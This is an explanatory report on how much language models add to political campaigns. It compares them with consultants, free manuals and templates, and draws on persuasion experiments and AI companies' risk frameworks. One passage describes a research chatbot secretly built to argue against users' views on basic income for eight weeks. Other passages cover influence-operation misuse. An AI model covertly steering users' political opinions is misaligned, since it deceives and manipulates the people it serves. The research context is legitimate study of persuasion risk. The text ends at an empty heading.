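# How Much Language Models Really Add to Political Campaigns: Measuring Their Marginal Uplift

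## What uplift means for a campaign and how it can be measured

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and can then write and converse in ordinary language. A political campaign can use one to draft a speech, summarise an opponent's voting record or plan a month of canvassing. People who run influence operations, which are organised efforts to sway public opinion while concealing who is behind them, can use one in much the same way. Campaigns did all of these things before language models existed by hiring consultants, recruiting volunteers and copying from free manuals and old templates. The marginal uplift of a language model is the improvement in cost, quality, volume or votes that a campaign gets from using it instead of the best alternative available to that campaign.

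### The work of a campaign

Campaign work falls roughly into seven kinds. In a city council race, planning means deciding where to focus effort, such as on four closely divided precincts in October. Research might mean finding out how the incumbent voted on a bus contract. Writing turns that fact into a speech or an email, and production turns the words into a printed leaflet or a video. Testing means showing two versions of the leaflet to different groups of voters and keeping the one that works better. Voter contact means delivering the message through a volunteer on a doorstep, a phone call or a paid advertisement. Fundraising pays for the rest, for instance through an evening of calls to past donors.

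A language model helps with some campaign tasks much more than others. It can do most of the writing and a good deal of the research for little money. It cannot canvass door to door, and it does not lower the cost of postage. It can draft twenty versions of a leaflet to test, but the campaign still has to find voters to test them on.

### Four quantities

As a subtraction, the definition reads:

marginal uplift = result with the model − result with the best affordable alternative

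Both results are for the same campaign, with the same budget and deadline. The result with the model includes the hours spent instructing it and checking its work. The alternative (the human baseline) may be a consultant, a staff member, a volunteer, a manual or a template, but it must be affordable, and consultants are too expensive for small campaigns. Without the model, a Senate candidate would hire a professional firm, while a council candidate might rely on a relative who writes well. The model could produce the same email for both and improve quality only for the council candidate.

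The result can be money saved, quality gained, volume gained or votes gained, and a gain in one doesn't guarantee a gain in the others. Suppose the council candidate has an email list of 5,000 voters. A freelance writer would charge $2,000 for four emails. A model, with a volunteer to check it, produces forty for $100. In a test on paid participants, reading the freelancer's emails raises support for the candidate by 2 percentage points (pp), for example from 40% to 42%, and reading the model's emails raises it by 2.5 pp. But only one in five people on the list reads campaign emails, the extra emails don't persuade the same readers any further, and only one in five of the changes of mind lasts until election day.

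| | Freelance writer | Language model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2,000 | $100 | $1,900 saved |
| Quality (shift among readers) | 2 pp | 2.5 pp | 0.5 pp |
| Volume (emails written) | 4 | 40 | 36 more |
| Votes gained | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In this invented example, the model cuts the cost by 95%, improves the emails by a quarter and multiplies their number by ten, and the candidate gains one vote. The result is sensitive to the numbers chosen. If the extra emails doubled the readership, the uplift would be six votes. The gain is small mostly because of the field discount, the fraction of an effect measured on recruited participants that remains when a campaign uses the message on real voters. Here it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04.

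The $1,900 may well be worth more than the better prose. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimate that conventional campaigning costs about $100 per voter persuaded. At that rate, the saving would persuade about 19 voters, at least for a while, if the candidate spent it on reaching people. An estimate should count the saving as either dollars or votes, not both.

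### How experiments isolate an effect

A campaign that starts using a model in September and rises in the polls in October may have risen because of a good debate. Researchers can rule out such explanations by randomly assigning participants either to receive a message or to join a control group that does not. With enough people, the groups will be much alike in age, party and everything else, so a difference in their later attitudes that is too large to be chance must come from the message. The control group often gets a placebo, such as a video on an unrelated subject, so that both groups spend time on something.

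Comparing a message with a placebo shows whether it persuades at all. To measure uplift, researchers also need a group that receives the human alternative. Chen and colleagues included one in an experiment with 5,198 participants. The placebo group watched an unrelated video, a second group watched a teacher argue that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, and a third discussed the proposal with a chatbot instructed to argue for it. The chatbot clearly persuaded people, moving attitudes by 0.363 points on a five-point scale relative to the placebo, but the teacher moved them by 0.349. The chatbot's uplift over the teacher was therefore 0.014 points, a difference that chance could easily produce.

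The teacher video was a demanding baseline. Chen and colleagues picked it because it had worked well in earlier research, and at three minutes it ran far longer than a normal campaign advertisement. A weaker video would have made the same chatbot look better. They also point out that earlier studies of persuasive chatbot conversations typically had no human or campaign comparison. Such studies can establish that chatbots persuade, but they can't measure uplift.

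Researchers can run these comparisons in two settings. In a survey experiment, they measure recruited participants' attitudes after a message or a conversation. In a field experiment, people receive the message in their ordinary surroundings and may ignore it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) combined the two in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a custom-built chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered an opening. The rest used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation on the subject, as in a survey experiment. The quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36.

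A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers vary, and dividing an effect by it allows comparison between studies that used different scales. In this experiment one SD was about 1.4 points on a five-point scale, so the open conversation's effect of 0.36 SD came to 0.49 points. Velez and colleagues also counted how many people supported a payment of $1,500 a month, as if in a referendum, though a stated opinion is not a vote. The open conversation shifted support by 21 pp and the eight weeks of quiet persuasion by 1 pp. A given shift in opinion produces a larger percentage-point change when more people start near the line between opposing and supporting, which is one reason to be careful when comparing headline figures from different studies.

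Each figure is an estimate with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For the open conversation, the interval ran from 16.9 to 24.9 pp, which leaves no serious doubt that it worked. For the quiet persuasion, it ran from −1.6 to 3.7 pp, which is compatible with no effect, a small backfire, or a gain that could decide a close election. So a study that detects no difference between a model and a consultant has not shown that they are equally effective. Uplift is usually a small difference between two effects, so researchers need many participants to measure it precisely.

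Asking people how persuasive a message seems is much cheaper than measuring whether it persuades them, but it is unreliable. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on raters' impressions, noting that perceived effectiveness rarely correlates with actual effectiveness. A campaign may learn from ratings whether its emails read well, but to find out whether better emails matter for votes, it has to measure changes in attitudes or behaviour.

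### Receiving and accepting a message

A voter has to receive a political message before he or she can accept it. The political scientist John Zaller separated these two steps in 1992, and Chen and colleagues build their framework on the distinction. In terms of probabilities:

chance of persuasion = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

Survey experiments measure the second factor, acceptance, because researchers pay participants to attend to the message. Campaigns spend much of their money on the first, getting people's attention, through advertising, canvassing, phone banks and digital outreach. Better writing mostly improves acceptance, so it has no effect on the four in five people who never open the campaign's email.

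The chatbot experiment illustrates how hard the first step, reaching people with the message, can be. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money, and they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the treated group. The researchers then added an economics story to each user's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, and exposure rose to 60%.

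The 0.034 SD effect is an average over everyone assigned to the persuasive chatbot, including the 40% for whom the subject never came up. If those people's views did not change, the effect on the others was about 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or 0.057 SD. That is still only about a sixth of the effect of one open conversation, so missed exposure cannot fully explain the gap. A passing mention is also a weaker message than a conversation devoted to the subject.

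A language model might also help with the first step, by writing a subject line that gets more people to open an email or by holding a conversation that some voters seek out. Chen and colleagues expect the risk from persuasive chatbots to grow as more people use them. They judge that, for now, campaigns can expand conventional persuasion much more easily than they can bring large numbers of voters to a chatbot.

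### Why the comparison matters for misuse

The same subtraction applies to harm. If a propagandist could already get a false news story written for an hour's low wages, a model that writes one adds little danger, even if the story is alarming. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. It defines marginal risk as the extent to which these models increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. In one of its examples, an open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the public internet. People reach quite different conclusions depending on whether they make that comparison.

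Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for an assessment. For a covert influence operation, an analyst would first name the threat, including who is behind it and with what resources, since a state agency with salaried writers has different needs from one person with a laptop. The second and third steps are to establish how much of this activity happens without open models and which defenses already limit it, such as social media companies removing fake accounts. The fourth is to look for evidence that the models add something to this baseline. The fifth is to assess how easily defenders could respond, perhaps with models of their own, and the sixth is to state the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how fast prices will fall.

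Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, including Musser's 2023 study of disinformation. They added that an incomplete assessment is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot by itself establish that open models increase the risk.

A task that was already cheap can still become more dangerous if AI increases its volume. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The crime is old, but the added volume may overwhelm the police. Propaganda could in principle overwhelm social media moderators in the same way, even if no single post were any better than before. This is another reason to treat volume separately from quality.

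The choice of baseline can also change the measured uplift. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparison with the status quo or with another release decision, such as offering a model only through a company's own service. A new model may add almost nothing to what a propagandist can do with last year's free models, so an assessment that looks only at the latest release will miss the large gain that a long series of such models may have produced since 2021.

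### Persuasion in AI companies' risk frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they require before release. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), removed persuasion in April 2025. It requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate in its harm or impossible to remedy. The "net new" criterion is very close to a test of marginal uplift, because it requires that nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, or for that cost, with existing tools and without frontier AI.

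OpenAI's stated reason has more to do with severity. It counts a harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, and it said that persuasion risks do not fit its criteria. The removal is weak evidence that the uplift is small, because OpenAI gave no estimate of how much its models add to a campaign, and a model could swing an election without causing harm on that scale. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the change. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), said the company would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

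OpenAI (2026) has since returned to persuasion in a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published on May 28, 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The new framework lists "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, as one of four risk areas. OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for cyberattacks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. In September 2026, OpenAI was still judging a new model under the Preparedness Framework in *Path to Astra*, which linked to the 2025 update.

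Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own as a "critical capability level", a threshold at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards. Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The baseline for "additional" is a world without generative AI, but when Google decides whether to release a model, it may also consider what other public models can already do. Google, too, calls the threshold exploratory.

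Google has begun to test for uplift with human participants. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India, including a comparison group that had no AI. The scenarios it describes involve investments and dietary supplements. Success in one domain did not predict success in another, and King warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it, so the results are a poor guide to how many votes a model could change.

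## What consultants, manuals and templates cost, and how good they are

The cheapest human baseline is free but takes time. A first-time city council candidate can download a campaign manual, copy a planning template and attend a training course without paying for any of them. A candidate for Congress usually hires firms, and a presidential campaign has both firms and a large staff of its own.

### What a free manual contains

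The National Democratic Institute's *Political Campaign Planning Manual* (2009) is a good example. The institute, a non-profit in Washington, advises parties and civic groups abroad. Its staff in Russia wrote the first version in the late 1990s, and candidates in Indonesia used a later one in 2004. The 2009 version, edited for Malaysia, is 105 pages long. Anyone may copy or translate it for non-commercial use if they credit the institute and send it a copy.

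The manual covers research, setting a vote goal, targeting, writing a message, planning voter contact, and organising staff, volunteers and the calendar. Most steps end in worksheets. For the vote goal, the candidate writes down the number of voters, the expected turnout, the votes needed to win and the number of households those voters live in. In a council district with 20,000 voters and an expected turnout of 30%, about 6,000 people will vote, so 3,001 votes win a two-way race. At two supporters per household, that is about 1,500 households, which a few volunteers could visit in an autumn.

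Another worksheet, the message box, has four parts: what we say about us, what we say about them, what they say about us and what they say about them. A challenger might write that she will put the bus contract out to tender, that the incumbent renewed it without bids, that he will call her inexperienced, and that he will take credit for low fares. She then knows which attack to prepare for. The manual is just as practical about leaflets, which it says should keep to a single topic and use headlines, bullet points, action photos and common language.

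A campaign using a manual still has to look up the last election's turnout and decide which streets to skip. A template saves part of this work. The National Democratic Training Committee's *How to Create a Winning Campaign Plan* offers a free one for Democrats running for office in the United States, with sections on the district, field work, fundraising, communications, budget and legal compliance. The template includes prompts for each section and formulas that do the arithmetic. The committee also runs free courses for candidates from school board to Congress, and says it has trained more than 130,000 Democrats. Such help isn't limited to one party's candidates. The *Small Business Guide to Running for Office* (2020), published by the business association NFIB, sets out eight steps for writing a campaign plan.

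Free manuals and worksheets still take time to use. If a volunteer needs thirty hours to read a manual and complete the worksheets, and the campaign values an hour at $20, the plan costs $600 in volunteer time. A language model that cut the work to ten hours would save $400, even if the plan was no better.

### What professionals charge

American campaign-finance records show what campaigns pay firms in total much more clearly than they show the price of a particular piece of work. *Early signs for 2026 political vendors*, an analysis of federal filings, notes that the reported payments do not separate a firm's fee from costs it passes on, such as airtime. A strategist's monthly retainer or a copywriter's fee can therefore be part of a much larger payment. An estimate for a particular campaign needs local quotes, because the result depends heavily on them. If the freelance writer in the earlier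 example charged $500 for four emails instead of the assumed $2,000, the model's saving would fall from $1,900 to $400. A strategist on an assumed retainer of $4,000 a month would cost $24,000 over six months, which is more than many council candidates can afford.

The evidence is better for congressional campaigns. Martin and Peskowitz (2017), in *Agency Problems in Political Campaigns*, compared what candidates paid 297 media consulting firms with the estimated cost of airing their television advertisements in the 2010, 2012 and 2014 elections. Candidates paid the firms between $1.41 and $1.44 for each extra dollar of airtime. The additional 41 to 44 cents covered production, staff, overheads and profit. The estimate is rough because the advertising data left out cable television, so some of the apparent markup may have paid for cable airtime. Random errors in the data would have the opposite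 effect, making the markup look smaller than it was.

Markups varied a good deal between clients. When the same candidate ran again, the markup was about 38% lower than the first time, which suggests candidates learn to watch their consultants. Republicans paid about 30 cents more per dollar of airtime than Democrats. Political action committees, which raise and spend money to influence elections, paid between $2.51 and $2.69 for each dollar of airtime. In the most competitive races, Martin and Peskowitz generally could not detect a markup.

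National spending is far larger, though the firms pass most of the money on to others. In *Campaign Consultants*, the Center for Public Integrity counted more than $1.78 billion in payments to consultants on federal campaigns in 2003 and 2004, which included a presidential election. Media consultants received nearly $1.2 billion of that and spent most of it on airtime. In the 2026 filings, the Democrats' national committee for House races had paid $4.6 million to a single direct-mail firm.

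### Creating content and delivering it

Congressional campaigns paid 47% of all their spending to media firms between 2010 and 2014, according to Martin and Peskowitz. The firms passed on just over a quarter of all campaign spending to television stations for airtime and kept roughly a fifth. That fifth had to cover filming, editing, negotiating with stations, overheads and profit as well as writing, so a model that wrote every script for free would save only part of it.

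Walsh (2019) gives a similar figure for the 2018 midterms: media consultants took about $780 million of the $2.6 billion that congressional candidates spent on media. Much of campaigns' other spending goes to firms that handle polling, direct mail and voter contact.

The proportions are similar in a small campaign that relies on post. Suppose a council candidate pays a writer $300 for a leaflet and 60 cents each to print and post 5,000 copies. Printing and postage come to $3,000, so getting the text for free would cut the total bill by only 9%. Email is different, because sending another message costs almost nothing and writing it is most of the expense. Campaigns also often use email to ask for donations, and the analysis of the 2026 filings found that a large share of political money is spent on raising more money. A model could plausibly save a larger share of the cost of fundraising emails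 than of television or post.

### Commissions and consultants' advice

Media consultants often earn a percentage of what their clients spend. Martin and Peskowitz cite a survey by the political scientist Matt Grossmann in which about 54% of consultants said they often charged this way, 44% often charged a flat fee and 35% often received a victory bonus. Some used more than one method. *Early signs for 2026 political vendors* puts the advertising buyer's cut at up to about 20%.

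A candidate with $200,000 left in September might ask her consultant whether to buy television advertisements or hire canvassers. With a 15% commission on advertising, he earns $30,000 if she chooses television and nothing if she chooses canvassers. He may sincerely believe that television works better, but he has worked on many campaigns and she may have worked on one, so she can't easily tell how much of his advice is expertise and how much is self-interest.

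The spending data are consistent with such a bias. A candidate with almost no chance of winning has less reason to buy advertising than one in a close race, and Democrats in nearly hopeless seats spent almost $800,000 less on television than Democrats in toss-up races. Republicans' spending, on which consultants earned more, depended less on their chances of winning. This pattern across many campaigns doesn't show that a commission changed any particular recommendation. Parties and donors may have had their own reasons for spending in nearly hopeless seats.

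A language model earns no commission on airtime, so a first-time candidate might benefit from asking one for a second opinion. She could also get advice without that conflict of interest from a manual, such as the National Democratic Institute's, which has a worksheet for choosing between methods of voter contact. The model's uplift here would have to come from applying that advice to her district and budget.

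### Whether professionals can tell what persuades

Consultants could still be worth their fees if they knew which messages work. To test this, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues collected 172 short messages on 21 issues, including marijuana legalisation and student debt (*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, 2024). The messages came from real advocacy, such as voter guides and prominent politicians' social media accounts (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024). In a survey experiment with 23,167 participants, the treatment groups read messages on three issues and the control group read none.

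The researchers then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict how much each message had changed opinions. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public overestimated how much messages change minds in general, but once the researchers allowed for that, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Even highly experienced practitioners and self-described experts on an issue did no better. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that 65% of the practitioners had worked in politics for more than a decade and that 91% had helped to develop messages.

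The study's estimates of each message's effect are imprecise, because fewer than 400 people on average read each of the 172 messages (67,215 observations in total). Even someone with perfect judgement would have disagreed with some of the estimates. But the professionals and the public were judged against the same estimates, so the imprecision does little to explain why experience didn't help. The sample of practitioners also leaned heavily Democratic, with 72% identifying as Democrats and 11% as Republicans.

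A more important limit is that predicting is only part of a consultant's job. Professionals had already chosen to use all the messages, and the differences between them may have been small. Broockman and colleagues did not compare them with messages written by amateurs, so professionals may still write better messages than amateurs do, even if they can't tell which of their own is best. By contrast, *Politicizing mask-wearing*, a study of seven messages meant to encourage mask-wearing, found that academics and behavioural science practitioners predicted the effects more accurately than laypeople, though all three groups overestimated them. Some professional experience also seems to help. Martin and Peskowitz cite a study by Mann and Klofstad (2015) in which phone calls to encourage voting worked better when firms specialising in politics made them than when generic call centres did.

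Campaigns with enough money can test messages in their own survey experiments instead of relying on intuition. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses an archive of such experiments by 51 campaigns. These tests are expensive because they need many participants. If support is near 50%, a simple comparison needs about 39,000 people per message for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point. Asking the same people for their views before and after the message can reduce that number considerably, but few council candidates could afford even the smaller test. Their realistic baseline for choosing between two leaflets is therefore someone's guess, and a relative's guess may be about as good as a consultant's.

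### How much conventional campaigning persuades

Ordinary campaigning has small effects, at least in American general elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier studies with nine of their own. For contact within two months of a general election, the earlier studies gave an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. On that estimate, contact persuades about one voter in 800, and at most about one in 175. Kalla and Broockman regard this as effectively zero.

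Their own nine studies followed door-to-door canvassers from Working America, a group that campaigns on economic issues. The canvassers spoke to voters face to face, so a weak result could not be explained by voters not receiving the message. These studies also found an average effect of zero.

Contact did have an effect in some other circumstances. The average effect was 3.2 percentage points in ballot measure campaigns (interval 1.4 to 5.0) and 4.5 points in primaries, although the interval for primaries, −1.4 to 10.4, includes zero. Kalla and Broockman attribute these effects to voters having no party label to guide them in such contests. Many American council elections are also non-partisan, so a council candidate may have more room to persuade than the figure of one in 800 implies. Contact more than two months before a general election sometimes worked too, but the effect had faded in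 the studies that measured it again later.

A campaign doesn't have to talk to the average voter, so it may do better than these averages. Kalla and Broockman's *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017) describes how Working America used early experiments to find persuadable groups. In one state, concentrating on those groups produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than conventional targeting would have. That is a large gain, but the field experiments were expensive, and the method worked only in some elections.

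The average also doesn't measure the effect of a candidate changing position, attracting news coverage or getting existing supporters to vote. Kalla and Broockman had less evidence about television and online advertising than about mail, calls and canvassing, and they acknowledge that campaigns might develop more persuasive messages. This last point matters most for estimating a language model's uplift, because the weak effect of human campaigning doesn't prove that a model's effect would be weak too.

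*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 professionally made television advertisements in 59 survey experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants watched one or two campaign advertisements or, as a placebo, a car insurance advertisement. On average, the campaign advertisements moved opinions of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale in the intended direction. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 pp, which was not statistically significant. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for attack and positive advertisements.

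Those participants had agreed to watch, so the 0.7 pp effect has not yet been discounted for field conditions. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found a similarly small effect outside surveys when they measured how digital advertisements with more than 1.1 million impressions changed the Democratic vote share in randomly chosen precincts. But most voters in 2016 already had firm opinions of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and advertisements that introduce an unknown candidate might have a larger effect. Participants in the survey experiments also saw an advertisement only once or twice, while a campaign may show it many times.

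A few advertisements could still be much better than the average. Coppock and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation of effects on voting intentions was about 2 percentage points. If that variation is real, choosing the best advertisement could matter in a close race, but their tests could not rule out chance. Hewitt and colleagues, using a larger archive, found small but meaningful differences between advertisements.

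These experiments also show how a single striking result can mislead. If journals had published only the statistically significant effects on candidates' ratings, readers would have seen one advertisement that worked very well and three that backfired badly. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* reports an estimated effect of 0.43 points for the successful one, about nine times the average. The same caution applies to a single experiment in which an AI-written message does unusually well.

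Changing an opinion on a policy is often easier than changing a vote. Chen and colleagues report that in the college tuition experiment described earlier, the teacher's video and the chatbot each raised support for the policy by about 13 pp. That is almost twenty times the effect of the presidential advertisements on voting intentions. Comparing a model's effect in a policy experiment with a human baseline from a presidential race would therefore show a very large uplift, mostly because one measures policy opinions and the other measures voting intentions.

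### Choosing the baseline

Suppose three candidates each have 8,000 voters to reach by post, and a model, with a volunteer checking its work, can write a leaflet that persuades one in 800 of them, or ten per candidate. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Candidate's position | Alternative without the model | Votes gained without the model | Uplift from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No staff and no time | No leaflet | 0 | 10 votes |
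| A template and a volunteer | A plain leaflet that takes a weekend | 8 | 2 votes and most of a weekend |
| A full team | A professional leaflet | 10 | A few hours of staff time |

The first row is easy to misuse. The candidate with no staff can download the same free template as the second candidate, so by the strict definition her best alternative is usually a plain leaflet, and her uplift is two votes. "No leaflet" is the right baseline only if she has no weekend to spare or would never have found the template. For candidates in that position, a model that answers questions late at night may be much more useful than a better-written manual.

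The model could add votes for the candidate with a full team if it produced a wider range of leaflets and the team tested them, but it could lose votes if staff spent their time correcting bad drafts instead of calling donors.

Even for an important, close race, an estimate should compare the model with the firm that the candidate could actually hire, which may not be the best in the country. Martin and Peskowitz, in *Parties and Electoral Performance in the Market for Political Consultants*, found that the highest-quality consultants generally do not end up in the most competitive congressional campaigns, where they would add most.

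## Comparing AI-written campaign plans and staff work with the human alternative

No published study appears to have compared campaign plans written by a language model with plans from a consultant or a completed template, though candidates can already get automated plans for free. GoodParty.org, which provides software to independent candidates in the United States, offers one with a vote target, a weekly schedule and a list of local events. Its advertisement, *Your free campaign plan. Built for candidates without a consultant*, describes the plan as what consultants charge thousands for and quotes satisfied candidates, but does not compare it with a consultant's plan or a free template. The nearest evidence comes from randomised trials in other kinds of work, and from organisations that have measured the time they save on narrower tasks such as fundraising emails.

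### Trials in writing, consulting and small business

Models clearly help people with short pieces of professional work. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) summarise two experiments in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* Noy and Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals and found that ChatGPT improved their writing by about 0.45 SD and reduced their working time by about 0.83 SD. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, the consultants completed 12.2% more work, did it 25.1% faster and improved its quality by more than 40%. Consultants who had started in the weaker half improved by about 43%, compared with 17% for the stronger half.

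Those models date from 2022 and 2023. Cruces and colleagues tested a newer one, GPT-4.1, in a trial in Argentina between September and November 2025. They asked 1,174 adults to read an email from a fictional boss, work through several sources of information, and write a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. The model raised scores by 1.242 SD among people with little or no education beyond high school and by 0.834 SD among people with more, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.548 SD to 0.139 SD.

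This task is closer to campaign planning than writing a press release is, since a candidate also has to make a recommendation from turnout figures, a budget and a list of volunteers. But the exercise took 21 minutes on average, and participants were given all the information they needed. The comparison group also had no help, while a council candidate could download a template, so the gain over an unaided person is probably larger than the uplift over a template.

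Cruces and colleagues then took the model away and asked participants to explain the root cause of the problem and recall its details. Less educated participants who had used the model did slightly better (0.171 SD) than those who had not. Participants who relied heavily on the model did well on the original task regardless of effort, but they did substantially better on the follow-up only if they had also put in effort. A candidate might similarly get a decent plan from a model without being able to defend it to a donor or change it when a rival drops out.

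The trial that most resembles a first-time candidate's situation took place in Kenya. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small-business owners in 2023. They gave a randomly chosen group a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, which answered each question with three to five practical suggestions, on subjects from motivating employees to raising chickens. The rest received free business guides from the International Labour Organization, so the human baseline was a manual. The adviser cost a few dollars per person, whereas most business training programmes cost hundreds.

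Over the next two months, the adviser had no detectable average effect on revenue and profits (0.05 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16). The interval rules out gains as large as those in the writing trial. With the adviser, businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse than with the guides, and those that had been doing well did about 15% better, although the interval for the stronger group (−0.02 to 0.38 SD) includes zero. The guides were also a weak baseline. Otis and colleagues chose them partly as a placebo, because earlier research had found that business owners rarely use such materials.

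The 2024 paper suggested that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead attributes the difference to which advice the owners chose to carry out, since both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. One milk seller asked what else to stock, tried selling the yogurt the adviser suggested, and reported that it hadn't worked.

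A candidate also has to choose among a model's suggestions, since it may offer ten ways of reaching voters when only two suit her district. The writing and consulting trials suggest that novices gain most from a model, but in Kenya the weaker business owners did worse with one. Cruces and colleagues also cite a trial in a university debating competition in which the more able debaters gained most. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably give better advice and help more with choosing among the options, though it still couldn't test them first.

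### A fair test of campaign plans

A researcher could compare campaign plans directly, at modest cost, by writing one brief for an invented city council race. The race would be set in a real state so that real election law applies. The brief would include the number of registered voters, turnout at recent elections, the budget, the number of volunteers, and local facts such as which neighbourhoods a planned bus cut would affect. The researcher would then collect four kinds of plan.

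| Source of the plan | What to record |
|---|---|
| A model working from the brief alone | Subscription price and minutes spent giving instructions |
| A low-cost consultant | Fee and hours worked |
| A novice completing a free template | Hours spent reading and filling it in |
| A novice working with a model | Subscription price and hours spent prompting and checking |

The uplift is the novice's result with a model minus the novice's result with a template or, for a candidate who can afford a consultant, minus the consultant's result. Comparing the novice's plan with one the model produces alone shows whether the novice improves the model's work or makes it worse. The researcher should randomly assign novices to the model or the template, and collect perhaps ten plans of each kind, because any one consultant may be unusually good or bad.

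Higher Ground Labs, which funds political technology for Democrats, used a sensible method of recording costs in a test of political advertisements. According to *Fear Not Humans, AI Is Not Here for Your Campaign Job*, an article in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, agencies received the same creative brief, with $7,500 to make a video and $1,000 to make an image. Each agency logged its hours, hourly rates and spending on tools. A test of campaign plans could use almost the same procedure.

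Experienced campaign managers would grade the plans without knowing who wrote them. Other people should separately check the legal deadlines, the arithmetic and the local facts. A plan could average eight out of ten and still give the wrong deadline for nomination papers, and a candidate who files a day late may not appear on the ballot. The checkers can confirm deadlines with the county election office and check most of the facts against the brief and public records.

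The model should have access to web search if a real candidate would. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) describes how practitioners collected hundreds of chatbot answers about the race for governor. Answers that used web search reflected the news within hours. Some that relied on training data discussed a prominent candidate's 2020 presidential campaign without mentioning that he was now running for governor. A campaign plan based on similarly outdated information might prepare the candidate to face an opponent who had already withdrawn.

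### Checking the vote goal

The number of votes needed to win is a good item to check because it has a definite answer. Suppose the brief gives 40,000 registered voters and the plan assumes a turnout of 45%:

40,000 × 0.45 = 18,000 votes cast

18,000 ÷ 2 + 1 = 9,001 votes to win a two-way race

A template with a built-in formula will do this sum correctly every time, so a model can add very little. Choosing the turnout figure is harder. A figure of 45% might come from a year when the council race shared a ballot with a governor's race, while a council election held on its own might draw 25%.

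The table shows how the turnout figure affects the rest of the plan. It assumes that the campaign wants to find one supporter for every vote it needs, that volunteers find one at every third door, and that they knock on 15 doors an hour. It also assumes that each expected voter gets one 60-cent leaflet.

| | 25% turnout | 45% turnout | 60% turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 10,000 | 18,000 | 24,000 |
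| Votes needed | 5,001 | 9,001 | 12,001 |
| Doors to knock on | 15,003 | 27,003 | 36,003 |
| Volunteer hours | 1,000 | 1,800 | 2,400 |
| Cost of leaflets | $6,000 | $10,800 | $14,400 |

If the plan assumes 45% and the true figure is 25%, it includes 800 hours of canvassing and $4,800 of post that aren't needed. With 40 volunteer hours a week, the canvassing would take 45 weeks instead of 25. The candidate might reasonably conclude that she can't win by canvassing and give up on it, when she could have won. If the true figure is 60%, her volunteers will meet their target and stop 3,000 votes short of what she needs.

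Each line of the mistaken plan follows from the one before, so a grader who reads it for general quality could easily miss the error. The checker should grade the turnout assumption separately from the calculation, and should also check whether the plan fits the rules of the contest. In a three-way race with the same turnout, 6,001 votes could be enough. If a tenth of voters leave the council race blank, 8,101 votes will win a two-way race.

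### Ways the test could mislead

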